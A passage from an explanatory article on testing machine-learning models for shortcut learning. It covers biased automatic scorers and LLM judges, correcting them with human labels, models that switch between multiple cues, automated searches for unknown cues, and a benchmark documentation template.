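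The score is the number of distinct valid answers that do not appear in the training data, divided by the total number of answers. For example, suppose a model writes 100 groups and 80 are valid. If 30 of those 80 come from the training data and 10 of the other 50 are repeats, the score is 40%. A model cannot raise this score by copying training data or by repeating one good answer. On all four tasks, a language model with 2 billion parameters scored higher and copied less after multi-token training than after ordinary training. The difference was smaller than with star graphs, where ordinary training fails completely.

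This kind of scoring requires a rule for checking whether an answer is valid, and no such rule exists for stories or essays. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that models trained in the ordinary way also plan stories badly, for example by generating a conflict first and only later a backstory to explain it. They acknowledge this would be hard to test.

The failure also depends on the model having to answer immediately. If it could first write the path backwards in its reasoning, the first step of the answer would no longer be difficult. A tester should run such a task both with and without written reasoning, because a model may pass only one version.

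## Checking that a test measures the shortcut and not something else

A model's score can drop in conflicting cases even if it takes no shortcut, and a model that does take one can still pass the test. A control edit helps rule out flaws left by editing as the cause of a drop, and merging cells that have few examples reduces the effect of chance on the scores. Four other problems need separate checks: the scorer may rely on the cue, the data may contain several cues, the tester may not know what the cue is, and the training data may not be available.

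### When the scorer takes the shortcut

Testers usually have another model score generated images and texts, because human judgement is slow and expensive. The scorer probably learned from similar data to the generator's, so it may also do worse on unusual combinations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a generator's images truly show a requested attribute, in usual and unusual scenes alike. The scorer wrongly reports the attribute in 10% of the other images. It recognises 95% of the true cases in usual scenes but only 70% in unusual ones. It will then report these shares:

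- Usual scenes: 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 61%
- Unusual scenes: 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 46%

The test shows a gap of 15 points, although the generator does equally well in both kinds of scene.

A scorer can also report things only because they are likely to be there. *HalLoc* (2025) tested vision-language models, which process images and text together, with yes-or-no questions about attributes and scenes that often occur together. The models did poorly, and for scenes they answered "yes" too often. In the example above, if false reports in usual scenes rose from 10% to 30%, the gap would grow to 23 points.

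High overall accuracy does not prevent such distortions. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) compared a classifier's gender labels for thousands of generated faces with labels given by people. The classifier was about 97% accurate, but its estimate of one gender's share was off by 4.98% of the true value. For pictures from Stable Diffusion, scored with the image-text model CLIP, the error reached 9.14%. One earlier study had reported an improvement of 2.35%, which is smaller than either error. These errors arise because mistakes in the two directions rarely cancel out. A classifier that recognises every man and 94% of women is 97% accurate on average, but if 60% of the faces are women's, its estimate of their share will be 56.4%.

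Scorers also become outdated. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 rescored 227 images that the original scorer of GenEval, a popular benchmark for image generators, had marked as wrong, and it marked 190 of them as correct. This only checks one model against another, and it leaves out the images that the original scorer had accepted, but it suggests that most of the rejections were mistakes. The size of the error can also differ between generators. *TIT-Score* (2025) reports that people ranked one generator second, while the automatic score CLIPScore ranked it ninth.

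Newer judges also miss errors. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 noticed errors planted in good outputs. The researchers made over 4,000 flawed versions of about 1,350 outputs and had people check them. In some settings the models missed more than half of the errors, and they did worse on generated images than on texts about images. They were most reliable when comparing the good and flawed versions directly, but a tester seldom has a good version.

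Some judges mentioned an error in their explanation without lowering the score. A tester should therefore ask about one attribute at a time instead of asking for an overall rating. The tester can also check whether a judge relies on a cue by planting the same kind of error in aligned and conflicting cases and comparing how often the judge notices it.

### Correcting the scorer with human labels

To measure the scorer's error, people need to label a random sample of outputs in every cell, without seeing the scorer's answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such labels to estimate two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the scorer recognises, and specificity is the share of the other cases that it correctly rejects. The tester can then correct the reported share:

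true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, specificity is 0.9 in both kinds of scene. The corrected shares are 0.51/0.85 = 60% for usual scenes and 0.36/0.60 = 60% for unusual ones, so the false gap disappears.

The gap disappears only if each cell has its own correction. Using the average sensitivity of 82.5% for both cells would widen it from 15 points to 21. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar effect when comparing two language models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much less reliable on Gemma's answers. The raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and applying the same correction to both models put it 33.0 points behind. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) likewise warns that its method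 of calibrating a judge may not protect groups that are absent from the labelled data.

Separate corrections can be very imprecise. For the biology questions, they gave a 95% interval from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the scorer only to refine them:

share = human share in the sample + λ · (scorer's share in all outputs − scorer's share in the sample)

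PPI++ sets λ to make the result as precise as possible, and λ approaches zero when the scorer is nearly useless. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true value.

Suppose people label 100 images of the unusual scenes in the invented example, and the scorer rates many thousands more. The corrected share then has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with about 5 for the human labels alone and about 4 for PPI++. With a scorer this weak, the correction formula gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone.

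An easier check is to add a second scorer. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports results from two judges, which come from different model families and answer the same questions about each image. If the judges disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement is less informative because both may have learned the same associations from similar images.

### When there is more than one cue

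A model can do better on a test for one cue by switching to another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which a network has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image has two cues, the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, each cue matches the type of car 95% of the time, independently of the other, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of the images.

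The researchers trained networks in the ordinary way and with the method of Sagawa and colleagues that minimises the loss of the worst group. That method needs to know the groups, so they supplied labels for the background alone or for both cues. The table gives accuracy, calculated from the gaps they report:

| Training | Usual mix of images | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
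|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.8% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 29.3% |
| Worst-group, background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Worst-group, labels for both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

With background labels alone, the network relied less on the background and more on the object. The accuracy lost when the object was unusual grew from 11.3 to 26.9 points. On a test set balanced only for background, accuracy would have risen from about 90% to 93%, hiding the new problem. Even accuracy with both cues unusual, which is close to a worst-group score, improved by 10 points.

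Training with labels for both cues gave a much better result when both cues were unusual. But when only the background was unusual, accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary training. The gap between that accuracy and accuracy on the usual mix still narrowed, because accuracy on the usual mix fell by more. A tester should therefore report the scores as well as the gaps between them.

Testing cues one at a time can also understate how much a model depends on them. With ordinary training, changing the background lowered accuracy by 14.6 points and changing the object lowered it by 11.3, but changing both lowered it by 68.5. Either cue alone was usually enough for the network to answer correctly.

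The same study looked for this effect in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in which many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Retraining the network's last layer on varied backgrounds slightly reduced its reliance on background, but the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. That difference is only three pictures, because the standard ImageNet test has 50 per class, and the overall drop in accuracy from the watermark hardly changed. The UrbanCars results are much stronger evidence that suppressing one cue can increase reliance on another.

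These models are all classifiers, but a regression model can switch from one cue to another for the same reason. If training suppresses one of two cues, relying on the other still reduces the average error. The protein data had a related problem, where selecting test cases to weaken the molecule cue left the protein cue in place.

The large combined effect of removing two cues may not carry over to regression. A classifier's answer changes only when the evidence for another class becomes stronger, so either cue alone may be enough to keep the answer the same. A numerical estimate can move a little with the loss of each cue, and in a linear model the two effects add up. Detectors are probably more like classifiers, because an object disappears from the output only when its confidence score falls below the threshold.

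If the inputs are editable, a tester can make four versions of each case: one with neither cue changed, one with only the first changed, one with only the second changed, and one with both changed. A balanced test set needs many more cases. With ten age ranges, five ethnic groups and two kinds of lighting, it has 100 combinations to fill.

### Searching for an unknown cue

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for cues in text classification:

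1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The software runs the code on the training data and keeps patterns that go with a particular label in two separate parts of the data.
3. It checks whether the classifier chooses that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
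4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks that the answer still holds.
5. The software measures how much the rewriting lowers the probability that the classifier assigns to the label.

On MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, the search selected ten patterns. Two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, relied on nine and six of them, respectively. Neither model relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although this pattern raised the odds of its label about tenfold. The search therefore needs its last step, because a pattern can predict a label without a model relying on it.

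In a check of 100 rewritten texts, the rewriting had changed the right answer in six. The software counts a pattern as used if the probability falls by more than 3 points on average. If those six changes each lowered the probability by 50 points, they alone would produce a 3-point average drop. For small effects, a tester should add a control that rewrites the texts but keeps the pattern.

The search also misses some cues. In a dataset of online comments already labeled for eight identity groups, it found six but not "male" or "female". Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that code cannot express cues such as topic or style. When they searched preference data for reward models, none of 95 candidate patterns survived in one of the six subsets. They could not tell whether that subset had no cues or only cues that code cannot express.

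Inspecting explanations of a model's decisions is an older way to look for cues. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background in X-rays and dog pictures (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They tested heat maps of the influential parts of an image, scores for named concepts, and rankings of the most influential training examples. When the tester knew what to look for, heat maps and concept scores could reveal the tag and the stripe but did poorly on the blur. No method reliably revealed an unknown cue. Heat maps also highlighted the tag in models that did not use it.

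Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a model, on a scale from 1 to 5. When people had no hint about the cue, their median rating of a model with a shortcut was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 with no explanation. A sound model received a 4 with heat maps or concept scores. The explanations apparently made people somewhat more wary of the model with a shortcut, but not enough to reject it.

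*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used a tool that groups similar heat maps to find sets of cases in which a model relies on different features. The tool worked poorly when features were complex or conflicting cases were very rare. Explanations can still suggest a cue, but a paired edit should confirm it.

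Adapting the automated search to other outputs would mean changing two of its measurements:

| Output | Association to look for in the data | Effect of the edit to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Difference in the typical target with and without the pattern | Change in the estimate, in the target's units |
| Located objects | How often a class of object appears with the pattern around it | Objects lost and gained |
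| Image or text | How often a feature of the output accompanies a pattern in the prompt | Change in how often that feature appears over many outputs |

A line of code can count words, but checking a photograph for snow would require another model, as in SpurLens. That model's errors would need measuring too.

A person must also decide which patterns are relevant. In two sets of film reviews, UNMASK selected words that express an opinion, which are relevant to the task. It confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as a sign that the last step works. But a rewrite that keeps a review positive must keep or add other positive words, so the probability might barely change even if the classifier relied entirely on such words.

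### When the training data are closed

Many developers do not publish their training data, so a tester cannot count combinations to find the rare ones. The tester needs a substitute for those counts to decide which cases are aligned.

When a model's training data are closed, one option is to look for possible shortcuts in open data of the same kind. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, an open collection of web images, and compared a CLIP model trained on it with OpenAI's original, whose data are closed. Adding the watermark raised both models' accuracy on cartons by 12 points. But the average probability of "carton" for these pictures rose by 13.8 points in the LAION model and only 1.8 in the original. The open data therefore helped identify a real cue, but the model trained on them was a poor guide to the cue's strength in the original.

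A tester can also examine what a generator produces when the prompt doesn't specify an attribute. Teo and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for the face of "a person", "one person", "an individual" or "a human being", and the gender balance differed markedly between these nearly identical prompts. A tester should therefore use several wordings. Even then, the results show only what the generator tends to produce, and its training data may have different proportions.

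Statistics about the world, such as the share of nurses who are women, are another substitute, but the training data may not match them, especially after the careless web scraping that *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions. Shaib and colleagues used the model's own correct answers, which are a worse substitute because a wrong answer may mean that a question was hard rather than unfamiliar.

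If two substitutes give different results for a cell, the tester should leave that cell out of the comparison between aligned and conflicting cases and report its score separately.

### A specification sheet

A benchmark's documentation should let readers check for these problems. The example below continues the invented test of an image generator with gulls and woodpeckers:

| Entry | What to record | Example |
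|---|---|---|
| Relevant features | What should determine the output, and in which deployment | The place named in the prompt should determine the background |
| Cue | The feature under test, why it may go with the target, and other likely cues | The bird's usual habitat; image style is another likely cue |
| Cells and counts | Training and test cases in each cell, and how the tester estimated unknown counts | Training counts unknown, estimated from open data; 200 images for each of four prompts |
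| Control condition | The same procedure with the cue pointing to the right answer | A gull by a lake and a woodpecker in a forest |
| Scorer error by cell | Sensitivity, specificity and number of human labels | 100 labelled images per prompt, with both rates for each |
| Average and worst-group scores | Both scores with intervals, and whether they are corrected | Background missing in 12.5% of images on average, and in 26% for a gull in a forest |
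| Behavioural counts | What the model did when it failed | Of 52 failures for a gull in a forest, 40 show a lake and 12 something else |
| Seeds | Number of training runs and outputs, and which variation the intervals cover | One finished model, 200 random starting points per prompt |

For regression and detection, the entry for scorer error should cover labelling mistakes, such as wrong ages or unlabelled objects. The behavioural counts would be the shift in predictions toward the cue in regression, and the numbers of lost objects, gained objects and false positives in detection. The cell counts should include any data used to choose between models, because Delzer and Bender found that this choice becomes unreliable when the data contain few conflicting cases.

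A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices. Testing a training method requires several training runs, while testing a finished generator requires several outputs per prompt. The final evaluation in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* averages four images per prompt, which halves the random variation between images for the same prompt but does not make up for having few prompts. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated their main experiments with three seeds but kept the same list of patterns, so their reported spread excludes any variation in the search for cues.
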